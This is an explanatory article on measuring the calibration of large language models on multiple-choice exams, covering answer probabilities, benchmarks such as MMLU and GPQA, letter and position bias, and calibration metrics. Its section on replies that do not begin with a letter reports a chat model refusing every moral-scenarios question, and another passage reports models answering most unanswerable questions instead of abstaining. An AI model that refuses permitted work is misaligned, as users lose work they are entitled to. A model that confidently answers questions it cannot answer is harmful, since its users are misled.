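# Calibration of large language models on multiple-choice exams

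## Exams, answer probabilities and what calibration means

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the forecast events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days when she forecast a 70% chance of it. The same test applies to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when it answers a multiple-choice exam. The model gives each option a probability, and it is calibrated if the options it gives a 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time.

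Exams suit this test because they come with an answer key. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, chose multiple-choice questions because each has exactly one correct answer, so researchers don't have to judge half-right replies or different phrasings of the same reply. The format is somewhat artificial because it always lists the correct answer among the options, which questions outside exams rarely do.

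### From the next token to a letter

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a score (the logit) for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for which token comes next:

P(y | x) = exp(L(y; x)) / Σ exp(L(z; x))

Here x is the text so far, y is a candidate token, L(y; x) is its logit, and the sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 2, it is about 7.4 times as probable. To write a reply, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

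Researchers give a language model a multiple-choice exam by formatting each question so that a letter is the natural next token. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) began each prompt (the model's input text) with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on some subject, then gave the question with four lettered options and ended with "Answer:". They compared the probabilities the model assigned to A, B, C and D as the next token and took the letter with the highest probability as its choice.

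Suppose the logits for A, B, C and D are 1, 3, 0 and 0, and every other token has a negligible probability. The softmax then gives answer probabilities of 11% for A, 81% for B, and 4% each for C and D. The model's answer is B, and its confidence is 81%. This confidence is calculated from the logits, without the model writing an explanation or being asked how sure it is.

When a model sees the answer options and picks one by its letter, it doesn't have to split its probability among different wordings of the same answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses the example of the first president of the United States. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both correct, so a model that had to write out the name would split its probability among such variants.

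### Base models, post-trained models and few-shot prompting

Developers build a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues documents. An exam question followed by "Answer:" resembles a page from a practice test, so a letter is a likely continuation. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, chat or reason, often by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. This produces a post-trained model, the kind most people use in chatbots.

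Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning (training by reward) can produce quite different answer probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that base models are often calibrated, whereas post-trained models may become less calibrated after reinforcement learning. The claim that "language models are calibrated" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of model the researchers tested.

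A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so researchers usually show it the format they want. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) established the terms for this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only an instruction and the question. One-shot prompting adds one solved example, and few-shot prompting adds several, typically 10 to 100 in that paper. The examples are only text placed before the question, and they don't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Fine-tuning does change the weights, usually by training on thousands of labelled examples.

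Hendrycks and colleagues used up to five solved questions per subject. The largest GPT-3 scored about 37.7% without them and 43.9% with them.

### MMLU and the harder exams

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), the exam that Hendrycks and colleagues built, covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam, and every subject has at least 100 test questions. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly using educated guesses because some of the source exams publish no statistics on their test-takers.

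"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, also reported an early calibration test on the benchmark, in which GPT-3 was poorly calibrated. The test compared the model's average confidence with its accuracy in each subject. Zero-shot, the two differed by up to 24 percentage points. With solved examples in the prompt, the largest gap fell to 14 points, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects rose from 0.63 to 0.81. GPT-3 gave some wrong answers with very high confidence. Asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, it gave a probability of 97.5% to 23, which is the number of pairs (the right answer is 46). DeepMind's 2021 report on its Gopher model had more promising results, which led Kadavath and colleagues to experiment with their own question formats.

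Several harder exams now stand beside MMLU:

- MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, which lowers the guessing rate to 10%. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced it, also describes removing trivial and noisy questions from the original.
- GPQA consists of 448 questions by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Highly skilled non-experts score 34% on it, according to the survey *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024).
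- Humanity's Last Exam mixes multiple-choice questions with short answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports a calibration error next to accuracy, but takes it from a percentage that each model states when asked. That is verbalised confidence, a different quantity from an answer probability.

Scores are approaching the maximum even on these exams. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and 88.7% on GPQA for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash when the model answered directly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists MMLU-Pro, the GPQA Diamond version of GPQA and the original Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy" evaluations in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. In October 2026, the firm moved its main index to a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

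High scores make calibration harder to study. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly leaves only five errors to examine. If it is calibrated, it will also rarely report a confidence near 50%, so the exam gives little evidence about calibration in that range.

### The definition

A model is calibrated if, for every value of p,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

The vertical bar means "given that". Of all the answers to which the model gave confidence p, a fraction p should be right.

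People sometimes mistake weaker requirements for calibration. Kalai and colleagues explain the difference with the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a rain forecaster. The loosest requirement is that her average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. A stricter one is that the two also match on days when her forecast exceeds some threshold. Dawid's own condition, from 1982, is the strictest and requires a match at every probability she gives. The loosest requirement is much weaker than Dawid's. Suppose a model gives half its answers 60% and the other half 90%, and gets 75% of each half right. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, but its confidence is too low in the first half and too high in the second. The subject-by-subject comparison in the MMLU paper also uses averages, so a small gap there would not have established calibration, though a gap of 24 points was enough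 to rule it out.

Under this definition, a single answer cannot show that a model is miscalibrated. A calibrated model should be wrong on one in forty of the answers to which it gives a probability of 97.5%, and the chromosome mistake could be one of these. The choice of questions also matters, because a model that is overconfident in mathematics and underconfident in history may look calibrated on an exam that mixes the two.

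*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence in a specific answer from uncertainty, which is the spread of belief over all the possible answers. A model that gives four answers probabilities of 40, 20, 20 and 20% has the same confidence in its top answer as one that gives them 40, 40, 10 and 10%, but the second model puts 80% of the probability on two answers.

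A model rarely produces exactly the same confidence twice, so researchers group answers of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two across groups.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A model that has learned nothing can still be perfectly calibrated. If it gives 25% to each of four options and picks one at random, it is right a quarter of the time, which matches its confidence. Kalai and colleagues observe that, for text in general, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all possible strings also meets their calibration condition without any knowledge of the language. A good calibration score is therefore no evidence that a model knows anything, and it should always be read alongside the model's accuracy.

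Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model whose confidence is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. This model is miscalibrated, because its answers at 0.9 are always right and its answers at 0.8 never are. But it ranks its answers perfectly. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This model's AUROC is 1, while the guesser's is 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Anyone who knows the pattern can remove every error by discarding answers below 0.85, but learning the pattern requires some questions with known answers.

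A model can score well on an exam and still be poorly calibrated. A strong model might get 85% of the answers right while giving 99% confidence to every answer it chooses. Its exam score would be far above the guesser's, but a user who trusted its confidence would expect one error in a hundred answers and get fifteen. This is overconfidence, which means that confidence is higher on average than accuracy. The AUROC can't detect it because it depends only on how the confidences are ranked, and subtracting 20 points from every confidence leaves the ranking unchanged.

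In real systems, too, one of these properties can improve without the other. Across 14 post-trained models, Plaut and colleagues found that the more accurate ones ranked their answers better (a correlation of 0.83) but were not detectably better calibrated. Some researchers prefer a single measure that reflects both properties, such as the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between a probability and the outcome.

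### What calibrated probabilities allow

The most direct use of calibration is deciding when to withhold an answer. If a calibrated model answers only when its confidence exceeds 90%, at most about one in ten of its answers will be wrong. Plaut and colleagues state the general rule that answering only when confidence exceeds 1 − ε keeps the chance of a wrong answer to at most ε. Applying the rule doesn't require an answer key. The drawback is that the model leaves the other questions unanswered, and the guesser from the last section would not answer any.

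Where to put the threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the cost into the exam. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold printed in the instructions. A model whose answer is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3, and at 0.9 it is 9. Overconfidence now costs something. A model with 90% confidence that is really right 70% of the time will answer at t = 0.75, expecting to gain 0.6 points a question, and will in fact lose 0.2.

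Ordinary exam scoring does not penalize wrong answers. GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam all give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can never lower a score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Even so, o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

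Eltahir and colleagues tested abstention directly by pooling the options of five reading-comprehension questions into one list, deleting the right answers to two of the questions, and allowing the reply "none". Two Gemini models had almost identical accuracy on the answerable questions, but one answered 28% of the unanswerable ones and the other answered 70%. Seven of eight models with downloadable weights answered at least 87% of them. This is evidence about behaviour and does not settle whether the models' probabilities were any good, because a model may have usable confidence estimates and still never act on them.

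That gap matters for honesty, which is why AI safety researchers first took an interest in exam calibration. Kadavath and colleagues argue that an honest system must be able to assess how confident it should be in its own knowledge, and they treat calibration as a first step towards that. Hu and colleagues want calibration to become a primary target of evaluation, especially for AI agents, which repeatedly decide whether to act, check a result or ask for help, and can spoil the rest of a task with one overconfident step. Their notion of calibration is much wider than the exam one and includes, for instance, the diversity of a model's writing. They also distinguish calibration from alignment, meaning behaviour that follows human goals, because a model can do what its developers intended and still be overconfident in its wrong answers.

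Calibrated probabilities also don't make a model's replies true. If a calibrated model gives B 70% and software picks the letter at random in proportion to the probabilities, the reply will be another letter 30% of the time, with nothing to mark it as doubtful. For free text, Kalai and colleagues (2026) argue that a well-behaved model should be poorly calibrated in the next-token sense, because a calibrated one will inevitably produce some falsehoods. The conflict between calibration and truthfulness is milder on an exam, because the researcher can read the probabilities directly.

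## Getting a probability for each answer out of the model

Running a model once on a prompt that ends with "Answer:" gives the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, but these rarely sum to 1. Suppose the model gives .50 to A, .10 to B, .15 to C and .05 to D. The remaining .20 goes to other tokens, such as "The" or a line break. The researcher can use the four probabilities unchanged, so that the model's confidence in A is .50, or normalise them by dividing each by their sum, .80. The normalised probabilities are .625, .125, .1875 and .0625, which raises the confidence in A to .625.

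Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, write normalisation as a softmax over the labels alone:

p(i) = exp(L(i)) / [exp(L(A)) + exp(L(B)) + exp(L(C)) + exp(L(D))]

L(i) is the logit of label i. This gives the same result as dividing by .80, because the sum over the rest of the vocabulary cancels.

### Whether to normalise

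Normalising changes calibration but not accuracy, because the top option stays the same. If the model is right on 60% of questions like this one, it is underconfident by 10 points without normalisation and overconfident by 2.5 points with it. Normalising can also change how questions rank by confidence. A second question, on which the model gives A .55 and the four letters' probabilities sum to 1.00, ranks above the first question before normalisation and below it afterwards.

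Most of the probability missing from the four letters, like the .20 here, reflects how well the prompt suits the model, and little of it can be doubt about the answer. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, started from the idea that a model favouring none of the options might put less probability on all four letters, which would be a reason to leave the numbers alone. They gave this idea up after trying four prompts on 20 models with the same exam questions. When the prompt asked for only a letter and then showed three solved examples, models post-trained to follow instructions put 99% of their probability on the four letters, and base models put only 24% there. When the prompt had three solved questions and no instructions, base models put 59% there and the instruction-following models put 36%.

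Without normalisation, a base model that puts 24% of its probability on the answer letters can't have an average confidence above 24%, however good its answers are, so it will look hugely underconfident. Müller and colleagues found that normalising greatly improved the measured calibration of a 24-billion-parameter base model from Mistral, and they recommend doing so.

Normalisation can also hide a failed measurement. If the letters together hold only 1% of the probability, the normalised figures are ratios of tiny numbers, but they still add up to 1. For the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, none of the four letters appeared among the 20 most likely tokens on any of 25,316 questions, and the software reported only those 20. The team then restricted the output to the four letters (structured decoding). This produced a letter every time, but they warn that forcing the format on a model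 that hasn't understood the task can produce valid-looking answers with little meaning. They also used the instruction-heavy prompt for their main results because it did best on average across all types of model, so they tested the base models with a prompt that suited them poorly.

### Letters or full answers

The older way to give a language model a multiple-choice question is to leave the list of options out of the prompt. The researcher puts the text of each option after "Answer:" in turn and computes the probability the model assigns to it. The most probable option is taken as the model's answer. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, calls this the cloze format. Its example is a school question about what the Earth's core is mostly made of, where the model scores "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" separately.

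Longer answers tend to get lower scores because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of three tokens with probability 0.5 each gets 0.125, while a one-token answer with probability 0.5 gets 0.5. Researchers correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens or characters. They also compare the answer's probability after the question with its probability after only the word "Answer:", which corrects for phrases that are unlikely in any context. The corrected scores are no longer probabilities, so to study calibration, researchers have to convert them into values that add up to 1 across the answer choices, and the result depends on the conversion method.

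An answer also loses probability to other wordings of itself, a problem that using letters avoids. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named it in *Surface Form Competition*. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the lost probability can't change the model's choice as long as it is smaller than the gap between the top two options. The same is true for letters. In the example above, A leads C by .35, so A would stay first even if all of the missing .20 belonged to C. The missing probability can still affect the model's confidence, as the move from .50 to .625 showed.

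Researchers still use the cloze format because weak models can't answer by letter. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter base model, throughout its training. It answered lettered MMLU questions at random until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze scores were already above chance. Strong models do better with letters. Llama 3 70B, a base model from Meta, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% in the cloze format on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

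Kadavath and colleagues argued in July 2022 for labeling answer options with letters because it improved calibration. They tested base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, using the lettered layout that DeepMind had used for Gopher. Calibration was worse with BIG-Bench's own layout, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out the whole answer. Adding five solved examples to the lettered layout improved calibration, and larger models were better calibrated in almost every case.

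Kadavath and colleagues also replaced option D on MMLU with "none of the above", which became the right answer wherever the original D had been right. Accuracy fell sharply, and the probabilities for D became badly calibrated. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples didn't help. Kadavath and colleagues had suspected something like this, because an ordinary exam only requires a model to weigh the options against each other, which it can do well without being able to judge whether any one of them is right. Normalised probabilities have the same limitation, since they only measure how likely each option is relative to the others listed.

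The models did much better when asked to judge each answer separately. When shown one proposed answer and asked to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False", the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on BIG-Bench, apart from some overconfidence at probabilities near 0 and 1. The difficulty with "none of the above" therefore came at least partly from the question format. These results come from four 2022 models, all from one company, and newer models may handle the option better.

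### The space before the letter

A model's tokenizer usually has one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front. In Meta's Llama 3.1, these are tokens 35 and 423. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the natural next token includes the space. If it ends with "Answer: ", the researcher reads the probability of the letter without a space. Published studies and testing software use both prompt endings, often without specifying which.

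*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on MMLU with 15 models, normalising over the letters each time. All 15 were more accurate when the space was part of the letter's token, and 12 had a lower ECE. The gains in accuracy were mostly under 3 points, but they moved Qwen 2.5 72B into first place ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The largest gain on any exam was over 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of a text. Calibration changed more than accuracy. The ECE of the base model Gemma 3 4B fell from 7.4% to 1.7%, which is enough to change whether it seems well calibrated.

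The study then varied other parts of the prompt for the base model Llama 3.1 8B, with no solved examples. All figures are percentages.

| Prompt | Accuracy, letter alone | Accuracy, space and letter | ECE, letter alone | ECE, space and letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5 | 63.9 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Labels in parentheses | 62.1 | 64.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Numbers as labels | 62.2 | 62.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
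| Space before each letter in the list | 61.9 | 63.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Options before the question | 44.5 | 48.0 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Average over option orders | 61.5 | 63.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

Putting the options before the question lowered accuracy by about 16 points, far more than any other change. *OLMES* recommends putting a space before every letter in the option list, so that the token in the list is identical to the one the model has to produce. The row on spaces in the list shows that, for this model, matching the tokens brought no benefit over the standard prompt. A likelier explanation for the gains is that in ordinary text the token after "Answer:" nearly always includes the space before it, so a prompt that ends with a space gives the model a sequence that was rare in its training data.

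### Solved examples

MMLU comes with five solved questions per subject, and researchers usually show a base model either all five or none. For Llama 3.1 8B, *Mind the Gap* found that five examples raised accuracy from 63.9% to 65.8% and lowered the ECE from 0.5% to 0.4%. This agrees with the 2022 results.

A smaller number of examples can make calibration worse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, gave Meta's first LLaMA models between zero and eight examples, repeating each test ten times with different examples. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, the 30-billion-parameter model had an ECE of .083 with no examples, .163 with one and .080 with eight. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 93% and then to 96%. This pattern was common, but on AGNews, a task of sorting news stories by topic, a single example cut the ECE from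 .261 to .043. On three of four question-answering tasks, the ECE rose with the first example and stayed well above its starting level, but there the model also wrote an explanation before answering, so the examples may not be the cause. On the fourth, Strategy QA, the ECE fell from .204 to .154 with the first example.

The variety of the examples matters as well as their number. When the team filled the 7-billion-parameter model's prompt with repetitions of one review instead of eight different reviews, its accuracy on SST-2 dropped from 95% to 82% or 61%, depending on the method of repetition, and its ECE rose from .064 to .111 or .219. It is therefore reasonably safe to claim that five varied examples improve calibration on a lettered exam, but much less safe to claim the same for one or two examples on other tasks.

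The letters in the examples can also influence the model's answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, asked post-trained models survey questions and showed them a dummy question with "Answer: C" to demonstrate the format. With this example, C was the most likely letter for Llama 2 70B Chat about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when they only told the model to start with a letter. Gu and colleagues choose their five examples by hand partly to avoid an uneven mix of right answers, such as four As and a B.

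### Bias towards letters and positions

Models favour some letters even without examples in the prompt. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on MMLU by moving every right answer to the same position. LLaMA 30B normally scored 53.1%, but it scored 68.2% when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 60.9% when the right answer was always D to 74.2% when it was always C. The 20 models tested had no consistent favourite, even among models of different sizes trained on the same data. Adding five examples sometimes reversed a preference, as when LLaMA 30B went from disfavouring C to favouring it.

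A model's bias toward certain options could come from their letters or their positions in the list. Researchers tested this by shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be labeled C, and separately by removing them. They measured bias by how much accuracy varied between questions with different correct letters. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the usual labels, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so most of this model's bias came from the letters. Some other models remained considerably biased without letters, and the bias of two versions of Llama 2 grew slightly, so position also matters, but its effect is hard to predict.

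A model that is biased towards answering A will be too confident when it answers A and not confident enough when it answers D. If the right answers are evenly distributed across the letters, these two errors can partly cancel, so an overall calibration score may not show them.

Newer models show less of this bias but still have some. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment of moving the right answer on MMLU and recorded the letter each model wrote. When the models answered directly without examples, the difference between the best and worst position was 15.3 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. The results for the smallest and largest models support the paper's conclusion that larger models are less biased, but the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a difference of 12.1 points, nearly twice that of the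 8-billion one. Adding five examples raised the smallest model's difference to 56.9 points. When the models were asked to reason step by step without examples, every model's difference was about 5 points or less.

High scores may conceal some of the position bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher named Tamba tried every order of the options on four commercial models. Tamba could detect the bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, a model gets too few answers wrong for the order to make a measurable difference.

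### Averaging over several orders

The usual remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders and average the probabilities that each option's text receives. Zheng and colleagues write it as

P(option) = (1/n) Σ P(letter attached to the option in order k)

where the sum runs over the n orders. Suppose the option that got .625 as A gets .45 as B, .40 as C and .325 as D. Its average is .45. Four options have 24 possible orders, which makes a full average expensive, so researchers usually rotate the list. Rotation takes four runs and puts each option once under each letter.

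Averaging tends to lower confidence. The highest value of an average can't exceed the average of the highest values, so whenever the model changes its answer between orders, the averaged confidence is lower than the typical confidence of a single run. This helps an overconfident model but might not help a well-calibrated one. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports that averaging over random orderings raised accuracy on 1,200 MMLU questions only from 69.8% to 70.1% and hardly changed the quality of the probabilities. On a multiple-choice version of some school mathematics problems, however, averaging up to eight runs steadily improved both the ECE and the Brier score, while accuracy stayed near 43%.

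Rotation also misses some effects of order. If the option texts are numbered 1 to 4, the rotations are 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123, and option 1 comes immediately before option 2 in three of them. If the model favors option 2 when it comes right after option 1, the average keeps most of that advantage. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) recommends a set of orders known in experimental design as a Williams square. For four options, one such set is 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132. Each option still appears once in each position, and because the set includes the reverse of every order, each option comes before every other option in exactly half the orders.

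Yuan and Yuan compared the methods on MMLU-Pro questions cut to six options. Qwen3.8-27B scored 64.0% with a single run, 68.9% with an average over six rotations and 69.6% with an average over six Williams orders. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from averaging over several orders, not from the choice of orders. Across seven models, the Williams orders added 0.7 points over rotation, which missed the significance threshold that Yuan and Yuan had set in advance. They had a clearer effect on stability. Rotation left 13.5% of the variation due to order in the averaged probabilities, while the Williams orders left 5.2%. The share of Qwen's answers that changed with the starting order fell from 14.2% with rotation to 9.7% with the Williams orders.

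Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe, a correction that adds almost no computation. It assumes that the observed probabilities are the product of a fixed preference for each letter and an unbiased judgement of the options. The researcher estimates the preference by rotating the options on a small share of the questions, perhaps 5%, and then divides it out of the probabilities for the rest. If the preference is .40 for A and .20 for each other letter, the example's confidence of .625 becomes about .45. In Yuan and Yuan's tests on two recent models, PriDe changed accuracy by only about a point, lowering it on Qwen3.8-27B and raising it on Gemma 4 31B, while averaging raised it by about five points.

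### Replies that don't begin with a letter

A post-trained model may begin its reply with "Sure" or a refusal instead of an answer letter. If "Sure" has a 95% probability of being the first token, the answer letters share at most 5%. Normalising their probabilities shows only how the model would answer in the rare case that it started with a letter, which may differ from the answer it would give after "Sure".

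Wang and colleagues measured how often a model's first-token answer differs from its written answer. They told six post-trained models to reply with only a single letter, took the most likely letter as the first-token answer, and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in the written reply. On MMLU, the two answers differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B Chat, 13.2% for the 70B version and 9.0% for Mistral's Mixtral. Using the first token also understated the 7B model's accuracy, which was 34.9% by that method and 41.0% for its written answers. But on the MMLU subject about moral scenarios, this model refused every question in writing, so the first-token method counted answers that a user would never have seen.

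When the model's most likely first token disagrees with its written answer, the written answer is usually more stable. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that it changed less when the researchers altered the prompt, and advises against relying on first tokens alone. That is good advice for measuring accuracy, but measuring calibration requires a probability, and a written answer doesn't come with a single one that the researcher can read off. A common compromise is to place "Answer:" at the start of the model's turn in the chat template, the markup that separates the user's text from the model's, and read the probabilities of the answer letters there. The researcher should also check how much total probability the letters hold and how often the most likely letter matches the written reply.

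### What a report has to state

Published scores often can't be compared because researchers don't report these choices. Gu and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B scored 59.4% and 60.2% on ARC-Challenge on one leaderboard, but were 11 points apart in Meta's own figures. Both sources used 25 solved examples, but the leaderboard used the cloze format and Meta used answer letters.

Calibration figures can differ even more. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports an ECE of 6.6% on MMLU for the base model Llama 3.1 8B without examples. *Mind the Gap* reports 2.6% or 0.5% for the same model, depending on the space. The number of questions may help explain the higher figure, because chance alone inflates the ECE in small samples. Of the 18 MMLU accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report, 15 are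 multiples of 1/285 to the last decimal, which suggests a sample of 285 questions. They also scored the probabilities of all four options, while *Mind the Gap* scored only the top one, but this is unlikely to explain the higher figure because Kadavath and colleagues found that scoring all the options gives a lower ECE.

To let others reproduce a calibration result, a report needs to state:

- the exact version of the model, whether it is a base or post-trained model, and any chat template
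- the full text of the prompt, including the style of the labels and the last character before the answer
- the number of solved examples, where they came from and which letters were correct in them
- whether the researchers read letters or scored full answers, and with what correction for length
- which token they read for each label, with or without the space
- whether they normalised, how much probability the labels held beforehand, and what they did when a label was missing
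- the order of the options, and which orders they averaged over, if any
- which questions they used and how many, and whether they scored every option or only the top one

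## Drawing the reliability diagram and computing the calibration error

A calibration test needs only the model's confidence in its answer to each question and whether that answer was right. Most exam benchmarks already supply both, yet developers seldom publish the result. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration figure in any of the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Readers therefore depend on separate studies, which compute calibration in different ways.

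### A diagram from 200 answers

Suppose a model answers 200 four-option questions. The researcher normalises the answer probabilities, takes the highest as the confidence, and sorts the answers into four confidence ranges, or bins. The lowest bin starts at .25 because the highest of four numbers that add up to 1 can't be smaller than that.

| Confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Accuracy expected by chance if calibrated |
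|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .25 to .45 | 40 | .35 | 14 | .35 | 0 | .20 to .50 |
| .45 to .65 | 40 | .55 | 20 | .50 | .05 | .40 to .70 |
| .65 to .85 | 50 | .75 | 34 | .68 | .07 | .62 to .86 |
| .85 to 1 | 70 | .95 | 60 | .86 | .09 | .90 to 1.00 |

A reliability diagram plots each row as a point, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The two are equal on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Here the first point lies on the diagonal and the other three fall progressively further below it, so the model is overconfident mainly when its confidence is highest. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) credits the diagram to a 1977 paper by Murphy and Winkler.

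The last column gives the range where a perfectly calibrated model with these mean confidences would fall on about 95% of exams. These ranges form a consistency band when drawn on the diagram. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses such bands to judge whether chance alone could explain a curve's distance from the diagonal. In the example, chance could explain the distance for the first three points but not for the last. With a confidence of .95, a calibrated model would get ten or more of 70 answers wrong on only about one exam in 400.

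A dot for five answers looks the same as a dot for 500, so the diagram also has to show how many answers each dot represents. Müller and colleagues print the number on every bin. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) draws the distribution of confidences in grey and marks the overall average with a cross. In the example, the cross would sit at a mean confidence of .70 and an accuracy of .64. In some published diagrams each point stands for an exam subject instead of a range of confidence, so readers should also check what the points represent.

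### The expected calibration error and its relatives

The ECE is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n/N) · |accuracy − mean confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total number of answers. In the example, the calibration error is (40 × 0 + 40 × .05 + 50 × .07 + 70 × .093) / 200 = 12/200, or .06.

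Mean confidence exceeds accuracy by .06, the same value as the ECE, because no bin is underconfident. If some bins were underconfident, the ECE would be larger than this overall difference, and it can never be smaller. The ECE has no sign, so readers also need mean confidence and accuracy to tell whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

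RMS error = √[ Σ (n/N) · (accuracy − mean confidence)² ]

The RMS error is .069 for the example. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is always at least as large as the ECE. Kadavath and colleagues considered the RMS error better founded in theory but relied mainly on the ECE because more studies use it. A third measure, the maximum calibration error, is the largest gap in any bin, which is .093 in the example.

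Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated". An exam can only estimate the quantity of interest, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy over an unlimited supply of similar questions.

### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score needs no bins, because it scores every answer separately:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

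Here p is the confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of .95, a right answer adds .0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds .9025, so a lower Brier score is better. If every answer in the example has the mean confidence of its bin, the score is .1975.

The score has three parts, where A is the overall accuracy:

Brier score = Σ (n/N)(mean confidence − accuracy)² − Σ (n/N)(accuracy − A)² + A(1 − A)

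The first part measures miscalibration and is the square of the RMS error, .0047. The second part, resolution, is .0376. It grows as the bins' accuracies spread further from the overall accuracy, that is, as confidence better separates easy questions from hard ones. The last part is .2304 and depends only on how many answers are right. Together they give .0047 − .0376 + .2304 = .1975. The formula is exact only if all the answers in a bin share the same confidence.

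Correcting this model's miscalibration completely would therefore lower its Brier score only from .1975 to .1928. A model can also lower its score by answering more questions correctly or by ranking its answers better, so *ConfidenceBench* (2026) is only partly right to describe lower Brier scores as a sign of better calibration.

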